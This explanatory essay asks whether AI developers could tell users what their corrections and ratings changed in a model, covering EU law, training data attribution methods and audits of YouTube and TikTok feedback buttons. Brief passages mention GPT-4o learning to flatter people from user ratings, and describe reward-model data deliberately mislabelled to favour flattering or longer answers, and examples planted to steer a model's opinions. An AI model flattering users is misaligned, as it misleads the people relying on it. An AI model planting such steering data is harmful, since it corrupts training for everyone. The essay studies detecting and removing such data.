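The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Under Article 13, a company that collects such information from someone must tell them its purposes, its legal basis and how long it will keep the data. If it later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell them first. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a public collection of chats with another company's model. The developer must normally inform the people concerned within a month, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A developer with thousands of unnamed people in its data will often rely on this exception.

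Article 15 comes closest to a use notice, though the user has to ask. The company must confirm whether it is processing her personal data, state the purposes and give her a copy, normally within a month. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person can also learn when and why staff consulted her data, though not usually which employees did so. The pharmacist might learn that someone opened her correction on 20 March to check it. But Article 15 does not mention dataset versions or trained models. A company could argue that listing training among its purposes is enough, without confirming that it used this particular message in a training run.

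She may also lose the right of access if the company can no longer tell which correction was hers. Article 11 does not require a company to keep identifying details just to answer such requests. It restores the right if she supplies information that lets the company find her data, such as a tracking code.

Mestre works in Denmark and could use Article 15 as well. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. If he doubted the company's answer, he could complain to a data protection authority, which can order a company to hand over information. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests that people misuse for purposes other than protecting their data, and a company might argue that a request made in a dispute over scientific credit is such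 a misuse. Anyone planning such a request would need to check whether the proposal has become law.

**Automated decisions.** Article 15 goes further when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release. A mathematical formula is not enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that claim against the person's right.

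An explanation of that kind resembles an individual notice, because both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but the explanation takes much less work. Dun & Bradstreet can enter a higher income into the same scoring system and see the new score. A chatbot company would have to change the training data and compare two models to tell the pharmacist what her correction did. The ruling does not require this, because training on her message is not a decision about her with legal or similarly serious effects.

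The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of what it trained the model on. Providers use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), where they answer yes or no to whether they trained on people's interactions with the model and whether they trained on data from their other products. If they answer yes, they describe in general terms the products that supplied the data and state whether the data were text, images, audio or video.

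The summary covers every stage of training, but it need not cover information that a model only reads while answering, such as a memory about one user. A user's thumbs-down presumably counts as an interaction with the model, while ratings by people the company hired belong under "other sources". The European Commission calls the required information on user data "minimal" and says that the summary does not replace companies' obligations to individuals under data protection law.

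If the answer were "yes", the pharmacist would learn only that the company trained on some users' interactions, whereas a "no" would rule out her own. The same is true for Mestre. Anthropic must answer the question for any new general-purpose model it has put on the EU market since August 2025, and a "no" would repeat its denial more formally. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to fine providers that break the rules on summaries up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not check whether a provider used a specific piece of content.

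A provider that keeps training a model on new data has to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change the summary materially. A company that released a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, could release more than 800 in that time. The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped material from a particular website, but it makes no such recommendation for users who sent feedback.

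Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms that recommend content, except those run by small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in choosing what to show, why they are weighted that way, and how users can change them if the platform offers a choice. A user who leaves a video early could learn from these terms that viewing time affects recommendations in general. The platform need not tell her how leaving that video changed her own recommendations, or whether that action was used in training.

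Article 16 requires more direct follow-up. When someone reports illegal content to a hosting service and leaves contact details, the service must confirm that it received the report. It must later tell them what it decided, whether it used automated means to decide, and how they can contest the decision. The person therefore gets a receipt notice, then something close to a use notice. The duty applies to each report, however many the service receives.

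The pharmacist's complaint would not normally qualify, because the chatbot's answer was wrong rather than illegal, and the chatbot generated it rather than hosting another user's post. Article 16 is still a useful precedent for a use notice, since a company can report what it decided about a correction much as a platform reports what it decided about a post. It is a poor precedent for an individual notice, because a platform can see at once whether it has removed a post, while a chatbot company that has trained on a correction still has to find out what, if anything, the correction changed.

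## Estimating what one correction changed

To find out what the pharmacist's correction changed, the company would train the same model again without it, put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers. The effect of the correction is the difference:

effect = *m*(model trained with the correction) − *m*(model trained without it)

Here *m* is whatever the company measures, such as the share of test questions about clarithromycin and simvastatin on which the chatbot warns the user. If the version trained with her correction warns on 93 per cent of them and the version trained without it on 91 per cent, the effect is two percentage points. A correction has a separate effect on each thing the company could measure. Hers might lead to more warnings about these two drugs and a few needless warnings about drugs that are safe together, but leave the chatbot's tone unchanged.

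This is a leave-one-out comparison. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that even laypeople can understand it, but that few organisations outside industry can afford to train some of the largest models even once. A company with millions of corrections can't retrain its model for each one, so researchers have developed training data attribution methods, which estimate the difference with less retraining or none.

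### One vote among many

The effect of one correction depends on how many other people sent similar ones. A small example with votes shows by how much.

Most reward models learn from votes for one answer over another, and each vote adds a penalty, called a loss, to the total that training minimises. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the usual preference loss:

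loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen answer) − *r*(*x*, rejected answer))

The user's question is *x*, and *r* is the reward model's score for an answer to it. The logistic function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*), turns the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the probability is σ(2) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is 2.13.

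Suppose a reward model learns only one number, the difference *d* between its scores for two answers about simvastatin. Answer A puts the warning in the first line, and answer B explains the chemistry first. The total loss is smallest when σ(*d*) equals the share of votes for A, so *d* = ln(votes for A ÷ votes for B).

| Votes for A | Votes for B | Fitted difference *d* | Predicted share who prefer A |
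|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 0.405 | 60.0% |
| 601 | 400 | 0.407 | 60.04% |
| 700 | 400 | 0.560 | 63.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.405 | 60.0% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.560 | 63.6% |

One more vote for A moves the difference by less than 0.002 on a common topic with a thousand existing votes, but by 0.154 on a rare topic with ten. It takes a hundred extra votes to move the difference that far on the common topic. Those hundred votes have a clear effect together, but removing any one of them would barely change the result.

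A real reward model has billions of weights and uses the same ones for many topics. Votes about other pairs of drugs also shift its scores for clarithromycin and simvastatin, so a single vote on a rare topic probably has less effect than the bottom rows suggest.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a finished model would shift if one training example had counted slightly more. The method is much older than chatbots; statisticians developed it to find data points that distort a result. In the form that Min and colleagues use, the influence of example *i* on a quantity *f* is

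−∇*f*(θ\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ\*)

- θ\* stands for the weights of the finished model.
- *f* is the quantity of interest, such as the score difference *d*.
- ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*, here one person's vote.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. Each slope gives how fast the quantity rises as that weight rises.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ\*. *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.
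- The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up, once *H*⁻¹ has rescaled the second list.

The minus sign reflects that training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The Hessian accounts for all the other examples. Where the average loss curves sharply, moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so one more example moves them little. To estimate the effect of adding one example to *n* others, the company divides the result by *n*.

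We can check the formula on the thousand votes. The model learns only one number, *d*, so every list has one entry. At *d* = 0.405, the slope of the loss for a vote for A is −0.4, the curvature *H* is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the slope of *f* is 1, because *f* is *d*. The influence is −1 × (1 ÷ 0.24) × (−0.4) = 1.67, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00167. The true change is also 0.00167. With only ten votes in the data, the formula gives 0.167, but the true change is 0.154. The formula extends a straight line from the current model, so it becomes less accurate as one example makes up more of the data.

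A vote for B has a slope of 0.6 instead of −0.4 and would lower *d* by 0.0025. A person who disagrees with the majority therefore moves the model 1.5 times as far as one who agrees, because the model already gives the majority's answer a higher probability.

For a language model, the Hessian is far too large to compute. Min and colleagues trained only a small add-on to their reward model, but even this had 42 million adjustable numbers, so its Hessian would have had nearly two quadrillion entries. They replaced the Hessian with an approximation that uses only products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 votes took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for the method they started from.

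These estimates are fast to compute, but their accuracy is uncertain. The textbook derivation assumes that training has found the single best set of weights, which large networks do not have. Min and colleagues say that computing exact values at this scale would be infeasible, so they tested whether the estimates were useful instead of checking them against exact ones.

### Influence scores on human feedback

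For these tests, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B reward models on 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had picked the more helpful of two answers. They planted mistakes by reversing 6.56 per cent of the labels in one version of the data to favour the longer answer, and 4.17 per cent in another to favour the more flattering one.

The quantity *f* was the reward model's loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons. A label looked harmful if giving it more weight would have raised that loss. When the researchers took one planted mistake and one other label at random, the planted mistake looked more harmful about 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for flattery. The other statistical methods they tried reached about 60 per cent.

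The researchers then looked for mistakes they had not planted. People inspected the 100 original labels with the worst scores, and a random 100 for comparison.

| Labels inspected | Judged wrong | Judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the worst influence scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

This would be very useful to an engineer cleaning a dataset, since a flagged label was more than three times as likely to be wrong. The scores are a poorer basis for notifying people. If the company had told all 100 labellers that their choice was a mistake, the reviewers would have disagreed with it, or seen no clear winner, in 53 cases.

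The scores also depend on which comparisons the company trusts. Fifty well-chosen ones were enough for good results, but the figure fell to 62 per cent when they came from a different dataset. To assess the pharmacist's correction, the company could use fifty pairs of answers about drug interactions that specialists had checked. A notice saying that her correction "made the model better" would then mean that it brought the model closer to these specialists' choices. If the trusted comparisons had favoured short answers, the same correction might have counted as harmful.

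In a second test, Min and colleagues simulated two labellers, who each scored answers by weighting ratings of their correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice, the expert, gave most weight to correctness and marked answers down for verbosity, while Bob used worse weights. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs of answers and Alice only 432. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels, worked out which labels brought it closer to Alice's choices and which took it further away, and adjusted his weights accordingly. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 per cent, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 per cent.

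No person played Alice or Bob. An algorithm set Bob's new weights by processing all his influence scores at once, and Min and colleagues concede that a human labeller would more likely look at a few of the most and least influential examples. The result shows that the scores contain information a labeller could use, but a real labeller might not learn from them.

These scores also estimate only a vote's effect on the reward model. A vote that changed the reward model may still have no visible effect on the chatbot, whose training also uses other signals. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adapts the influence formula to this method, so the scores estimate a vote's effect on the chatbot more directly.

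### Why the same data can give different models

Suppose the company could afford the leave-one-out comparison and trained one version with the pharmacist's correction and one without. The two would differ even if her correction had no effect, because training software shuffles the examples into a random order and some models start from random weights.

If chance alone makes the share of warnings vary by about one percentage point between training runs, the company can easily detect a group of reports that adds two points. With two runs that include the reports and two that don't, the effect would be twice as large as the remaining uncertainty. If the pharmacist's correction adds a hundredth of a point, the company would need 80,000 runs of each kind to be equally certain. The number of runs grows with the square of the precision, as Hammoudeh and Lowd explain, so an effect ten times smaller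 needs a hundred times as many runs.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that random variation between training runs often obscures the influence of a single example. They recommend trusting an estimate only when the example affects a prediction consistently across runs. Such cases were rare in their experiments.

**Comparing many runs.** *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the result of training as a range of possible models instead of one. It compares the range produced when an example is included to the range produced when it is left out. The two ranges can differ in spread as well as in average. In a small demonstration, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. A correction of this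 kind would make the next version more predictable, and a comparison of averages would miss that effect.

Their tests also show how many training runs it can take to detect the effect of a single example. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, removed one example at a time, and compared the predicted effect of each removal with the effect of actually retraining. In individual runs the correlation between the two was close to zero, meaning almost no agreement. When they averaged over hundreds of runs, it approached 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The single examples did have an effect, but it was tiny compared with the noise in any one run. This many runs were practical for a network with about 34,000 weights, but nobody will train a commercial chatbot hundreds of times to measure the effect of one correction.

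Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show in *f-INE* how arbitrary an influence score from one training run can be. They trained a network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the positions of two images of the digit 1 in the training order. The same image received a high score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

One proposal is to measure an example's influence by how easily someone could tell models trained with it from models trained without it. The idea comes from research on differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what a model is likely to do. If results from the two sets of models form bell curves a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the best possible guess is right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. At three standard deviations, it is right 93 per cent of the time. A company could send individual notices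 only when this figure is high.

Even then, it would have to choose what to report. In one of the paper's examples, removing one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1 per cent, while removing another raises it by 1 per cent in one training run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but people use one released model, and the second data point most likely made no difference to it.

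Panda and colleagues estimate their measure from a single training run by comparing the updates at each step. On Llama-3.1-8B, the measure reliably found examples the researchers had planted to steer the model's opinions. Unlike an ordinary thumbs-down, those examples were written to have an effect.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared the noise between training runs with the effect of changing the training data, using three tasks, in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They trained models on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, 20 or 40 times on each half, and divided the variation between runs on the same half by the variation that came from changing the half. The ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

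For the image classifier, chance accounted for more than three times as much variation as which 25,000 of the 50,000 training images were used. Chance accounted for a smaller share of the variation in the language models, probably partly because every run started from the same pretrained weights.

None of these ratios is for a single example. GPT-2's training data consisted of 4,656 passages. If each passage had an effect of similar size and the effects added up, the ratio for one passage would be about 4,656 times larger, or roughly 1,800. This rough calculation suggests why a method that works for half a dataset may not help one user.

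Noise also makes good attribution methods look inaccurate. With a ratio of 3.43, a method that perfectly predicted the average effect of the data would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the results of single training runs. Vary and colleagues adjust for this, and can reproduce a standard accuracy test with between a half and a fifth of the usual retraining. A company that wanted to publish estimates could use the same adjustment to check its method with less retraining.

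### Fixing the randomness

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead removes chance from training by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that the same data always produce the same model. It then estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different data, whereas other methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average.

MAGIC computes the influence of every training example exactly, without approximating the Hessian. It starts from the finished model and a chosen measurement, such as the loss on one test question. It then goes back through training one step at a time, reloading or recomputing the model's state and calculating how much each example used in that step contributed to the measurement. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all steps.

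Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing a random 1 per cent of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed 20 per cent of the data.

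Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the result for GPT-2 in *Bergson*, a free software library for attribution. MAGIC reached 0.98, while a common version of influence functions reached 0.26. They also trained only a small add-on to a model with seven billion weights, and used MAGIC to find the words that had taught the model about dangerous biology. Removing the most influential tenth of the text raised the model's loss on a biology test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth.

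All of these tests removed many pieces of data at once. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, left out single examples, each from one step of a fixed training run. Their method accounts for AdamW, the procedure that most developers now use to update weights, while earlier methods assumed a simpler one. For GPT-2, its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the true effects, depending on the size of the training steps, compared with 0.37 to 0.48 for the earlier method. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.67, compared with 0.16 to 0.33.

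Errors build up over the training steps that follow a correction, so its effect is harder to estimate if it came early in training. Smaller steps make the estimates more accurate. A correlation of 0.5 between estimated and actual effects would help an engineer sorting thousands of corrections, but the estimate for any one of them could be badly wrong.

| Method | Cost | Tested by, and on what |
|---|---|---|
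| Averaging over retrained models | Hundreds of training runs | Mlodozeniec and colleagues: a network with about 34,000 weights |
| Influence functions for reward models | About 11 hours for 100,000 votes | Min and colleagues: an add-on to Llama-3-8B |
| Telling runs apart (f-INE) | One training run | Panda and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B |
| MAGIC | Three to five times the cost of training, for each measurement | Ilyas and Engstrom: Gemma-2B; Quirke and colleagues: an add-on to a 7-billion-weight model |
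| Single examples under AdamW | Grows in proportion to the number of training steps | Deng and colleagues: Llama 3.2-1B |

The computation MAGIC needs depends on how many behaviours the company asks about, because one calculation scores every correction in the training data for a single behaviour. Finding which of a million corrections did most to produce the warning about simvastatin would take the computation of three to five training runs. If 10,000 users had each corrected a different behaviour, analysing all of those behaviours would take the computation of at least 30,000 runs.

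The pharmacist would probably want an estimate for the version released on 11 June, since that is the one people use, rather than an average over versions the company might have trained. But part of the effect may be due to the order in which the model happened to see the data. If her correction mattered only because it came late in training, "the chatbot now gives this warning because of you" would be true of this version but might not be true of the next, even if the company trained both on the same data.

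### What the company could truthfully say

A company doesn't need these methods to send a receipt notice or a use notice, because neither describes the effects of a correction. For a use notice, the company only has to check its provenance record.

To support a group notice, the company can go back to the checkpoint from just before it added the feedback and rerun only the last stage of training, several times with the whole group of reports and several times without it. It could then write, "We trained this version with and without 3,000 reports about drug interactions. With them, it gave the right warning in 94 per cent of our tests, and without them in 88 per cent." This comparison is stronger evidence than one between the old and new versions, which may differ in many other ways.

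Adding up individual estimates is a less reliable way to get the same figure. In the vote example, multiplying the effect of the first extra vote by a hundred gives 0.167, but the hundred votes together moved the difference by 0.154. This gap is small, but MAGIC's loss of accuracy at 20 per cent suggests that it grows with the size of the group.

Attribution can also help a company discover effects it did not expect. Quirke and colleagues describe a procedure for behaviours with no single right answer. The model writes several answers, a second model scores each for the behaviour, and software estimates which training examples contributed to that behaviour. In 2025 Jaburi and colleagues used this procedure to find data that had made a model broadly harmful, and removing the data reduced the harm at least about as much as a leading content filter did. OpenAI might use the same procedure to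 learn which examples made GPT-4o flatter people. But users' ratings reached that model through a reward signal, so OpenAI would also have to trace the ratings' influence through the reward model.

An individual notice about the shared model is much harder to justify. If any one of forty pharmacists' reports would have been enough to fix an error, the leave-one-out effect of each is zero. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging a report's effect over every combination of the others, and would give each pharmacist a fortieth of the credit. To compute it exactly for a whole dataset, the company would have to retrain on every possible subset, which Quirke and colleagues call infeasible even for tiny datasets. Giving a pharmacist a fortieth of the credit also doesn't mean that the chatbot would have answered differently without that pharmacist's report.

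An individual notice makes most sense when the correction concerns a rare topic on which almost nobody else sent one, because its effect may then be large enough to detect. The company could confirm the effect by repeating the last stage of training several times with and without the correction. It might then tell the pharmacist, "In our tests, versions trained with your correction warned about these two drugs more often than versions trained without it." Because this requires several training runs per person, the company could do it for a handful of serious errors, such as those that might injure a patient, but not for everyone who presses thumbs-down.

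The company can estimate the effect of a correction stored in memory without retraining the model. If the pharmacist's account has a note that she wants interaction warnings, the company can ask the model the same question fifty times with the note and fifty times without it, then compare the number of warnings.

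## What people do when they learn the effect of their feedback

Tracking corrections and reporting back on them costs a company money, so it needs a reason to do both. There are three main arguments for telling users.

People who know what their corrections do can make more accurate ones. If a pharmacist knew that the company trained on ratings and threw away written comments, she might send her warning about clarithromycin as a safety report instead of a comment.

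Another reason to tell users is fairness. A user who checks a chatbot's answers about medicines does skilled work that the company gets for free. She can't judge whether the exchange is fair without knowing what the company did with her work, even if the company argues that she volunteered and will benefit from a better chatbot.

Finally, people can use this information to oversee the company. A pharmacist who learns that the company discarded her warning has grounds for a complaint. If forty pharmacists compare such notices, they have evidence that the company ignores reports of a dangerous error.

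Most of the evidence on these arguments comes from video feeds, film ratings and small classifiers.

### Trial and error on YouTube

In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons work. For *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that could add a "Stop recommending" button to videos. The *Quantitative study* explains that the extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a signal: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the person's watch history. In the fifth group the button did nothing, and the sixth had no button.

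Over nearly seven months, 6,147 volunteers rejected 30,314 videos. Research assistants then examined 44,434 pairs, each containing a rejected video and a later recommendation, and marked the recommendation as bad if the two were similar. Compared with a dummy button, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, removal from history 29 per cent, "dislike" 12 per cent and "not interested" 11 per cent.

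A volunteer could hardly have noticed that difference in her own feed, because it changes every day. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3 per cent of participants saw no change after using YouTube's controls, 23 per cent had mixed results and 27.6 per cent said the unwanted videos had stopped. Many people tried one button after another. Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations* reports that some watched while logged out or used a VPN.

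YouTube objected to how Mozilla had judged the buttons. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company also said that the report did not take into account how its systems work.

The objection has some merit. Mozilla concedes that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress every later video on a topic. Its measure also probably favours the button that blocks channels, since similar videos often come from the same channel. But if the buttons do less than people expect, YouTube has a reason to explain what they do. Mozilla asked YouTube to provide clear information about the controls and to make sure that they "actually shape recommendations".

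### Later audits

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result from tests with automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheist criticism of religion, and then repeated a single action 40 times to get rid of the topic. "Not interested", the weakest button in Mozilla's audit, worked best, cutting the topic's share of home-page recommendations by 88 per cent on average. No button had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

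The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults and weighted the answers to represent the country's adult YouTube users. The effectiveness ratings in the table come only from people who had used the button to try to stop unwanted recommendations.

| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) | Users who knew of it | Users' rating of its effectiveness, from 1 to 5 |
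|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45%, depending on which videos | 94% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that users wrongly think "don't recommend channel" works better than "not interested". Yet the users' ranking matches Mozilla's except for the last two buttons, which Mozilla found about equally weak. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each on average and went on watching whatever they liked, while Liu and colleagues' automated accounts clicked up to 40 times and watched nothing else on the topic. "Not interested" may do little when someone uses it occasionally and a lot when someone uses it persistently.

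These results partly support the argument from accuracy. Almost half of users did not know about a button that might have helped them, and researchers disagree about which button works best. YouTube could clear up much of this confusion by stating what each button does. But neither audit tested whether people choose better once they know.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a more exact way to audit TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They recorded the data sent to TikTok while videos played on one account, then replayed it from new accounts so that TikTok treated these copies as if they had the same history. The researchers could then give feedback from one copy and not another. This resembles a leave-one-out comparison but requires only another account.

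In a test with cooking videos, copies of an account that kept watching them got feeds that were 30.5 per cent cooking videos. Copies that skipped the videos got 16 per cent, and copies that marked them "Not Interested" got 4.75 per cent, close to the level for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. In ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the "Not Interested" button worked significantly better than skipping.

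The researchers then made some accounts start watching the topic again. The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped such videos, and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had used the button. Bringing a topic back is reasonable when someone has started watching cooking videos again, but less welcome when someone trying to give up betting watches one video in a weak moment.

In earlier studies, TikTok users complained that the "Not Interested" button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the button can have a measurable effect and still disappoint people who expected more. They also note that it is hard to find, since users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

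The three audits bear on the argument from oversight because they show that outsiders can find out a good deal without a company's help, though it takes a lot of work. Mozilla needed thousands of volunteers, and Kaplan and colleagues had to reverse-engineer parts of TikTok's app.

### Feeds that show what they have inferred

Becca Ricks, who co-wrote Mozilla's report, told Engadget that platforms should ask people what they want instead of only watching what they do. Some platforms now do both. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm", a page that lists the topics Instagram has inferred a user likes and lets her add topics or ask for more or less of one. The feature began with short videos in the United States in December 2025, and by June 2026 it covered all of Instagram's main feeds worldwide, in English. TikTok has a similar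 tool called Manage Topics, though Search Engine Land describes its controls as broader.

For implicit feedback, such a page shows a user more than a general privacy policy does. If she has lingered over running videos, she can see that Instagram has inferred she likes running, and can correct the inference. When Instagram recommends a post because of one of her listed interests, it adds a label such as "From Running". Instagram can truthfully give her this individual notice because the interest belongs to her account, like a note in a chatbot's memory.

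Instagram's list of topics is less informative about how the topics got there. AI generates the summary, and Instagram's announcement doesn't describe a way to see which videos led to a topic or whether the list is complete. It also doesn't report how much a user's edits change her feed. Social Media Today wrote that the feature might give people "at least the illusion" of influence. Researchers could measure the effect of an edit by removing a topic from one of two copied accounts and comparing their feeds.

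### What film ratings were worth

Researchers at the University of Minnesota run MovieLens, a free site that recommends films based on members' ratings. A rating is like a correction to a shared model because it helps other members as well as the person who gives it.

Rashid, Ling and colleagues (2006), in *Motivating Participation by Displaying the Value of Contribution*, showed each of 160 MovieLens members a list of 150 films she had probably seen. Each film had between half a smiley face and three beside it. In four groups of 32 members, more smileys meant that a rating would be more valuable to the member herself, to fans of the kinds of film she liked, to fans of kinds she disliked, or to all MovieLens users, depending on the group. In the control group, the smileys showed only how likely the member was to have seen the film.

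The researchers estimated how much a rating helped other members by hiding some of a film's ratings and measuring how the accuracy of recommendations changed. They did this for 1,000 films and used the results to predict the value of one more rating for any film. The predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation, so the smileys, which members saw before rating anything, were rough forecasts of a rating's value.

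| Who would benefit | Chance that a member rated a given film | Wanted smileys on the site, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fans of films she liked | 15.8% | 3.0 |
| All users | 10.2% | 3.1 |
| Nobody named (control) | 7.4% | 2.7 |
| The member herself | 7.2% | 3.9 |
| Fans of films she disliked | 5.9% | 3.0 |

Members told that a rating would help people with similar tastes were about twice as likely to rate a film as those in the control group. Members told that a rating would improve their own recommendations rated almost no differently from the control group, although they were the keenest to keep the smileys. Rashid and colleagues suspect that these members did not believe the claim because they had noticed that their recommendations no longer improved when they rated more films. The groups were small and the test lasted one sitting. The smileys for disliked kinds of film may also have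 led members to films they had no opinion about.

The form of the message matters too. In *Using Social Psychology to Motivate Contributions to Online Communities*, Beenen, Ling and colleagues (2004) increased contributions by reminding MovieLens members that their ratings were unique. But Rashid and colleagues report that emails explaining the value of ratings made people contribute less than emails that did not mention it, and suggest that members felt pushed and resisted.

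Some people also do less when they learn how much they have already done. In *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities* (2009), Chen, Harper and colleagues sent members a newsletter with the median number of ratings, the number that half the members exceed. Over the next month, members below the median gave 530 per cent more ratings, while those above it gave 62 per cent fewer. A 530 per cent increase may add few ratings if these members had been rating very little. For example, if one member goes from 2 ratings a month to about 13 and another from 30 to 11, the site gets fewer ratings overall.

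A site that only wanted more ratings could therefore send the figure to members below the median and keep it from the rest. But under the fairness argument, the people who have contributed most have the strongest claim to know. A member who learns that she has done more than her share and decides to stop has made good use of the information. A company can learn from the MovieLens experiments how members of a free research site respond to such messages, but not what a profitable company owes its users.

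### Errors people could see but not fix

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on what happens when people can see why a model is wrong, with and without a way to correct it. In each experiment, 180 people reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". Half the participants also saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. A third could give no feedback, a third could mark each decision right or wrong, and a third could name three words that the classifier should use. The classifier was 76.5 per cent accurate in the first experiment and 94.4 per cent accurate in the second.

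With the weaker classifier, people who saw the words that influenced its decisions were more frustrated and trusted it less, while people who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted it more. The worst combination was therefore seeing the classifier's reasoning without being able to correct it. Participants' written comments mostly complained about the errors themselves, and seeing the influential words did not increase frustration significantly more among people who could not give feedback than among those who could. The researchers had expected people to be frustrated because they couldn't fix the errors.

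With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. Participants trusted it less when they were asked for important words but not shown the classifier's own than when they were neither asked for words nor shown any.

Explanations did not make people's corrections more useful. When the researchers retrained the weaker classifier on each participant's feedback, its accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent on average with right-or-wrong labels and 86.2 per cent with suggested words. Seeing an explanation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. However, Smith-Renner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people corrected a similar classifier better when they could see its important words and change them.

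The participants learned why the classifier had made a decision but never saw what their feedback changed, so none of this tests the argument from accuracy directly. The closest test is the simulation with Alice and Bob, which had no human participants.

Many people believed that the classifier would improve even without feedback. Of those who had given the weaker classifier no feedback, 47 per cent expected it to do better on new emails, and 53 per cent thought it would now correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. One explained that such programs "get better as they function". A company that tells users nothing may therefore leave them with a mistaken idea of what the model learns from them.

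### How far this carries over to shared language models

The people in these studies had far more influence on the model than someone who corrects a chatbot. Smith-Renner and colleagues trained their weaker classifier on 16 emails, so one participant's 20 labels more than doubled its training data. They trained the better classifier on 200 emails, and 20 labels raised its accuracy by only 0.7 points. Meta trained its reward model for heart reactions on a million examples.

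Trial and error worked badly on YouTube, and it is hardly possible for the pharmacist. A YouTube user can check whether her feed has changed the next day, but the pharmacist would have to wait for a new version of the chatbot and then ask again about clarithromycin and simvastatin. She has little reason to do that, because she already knows the answer.

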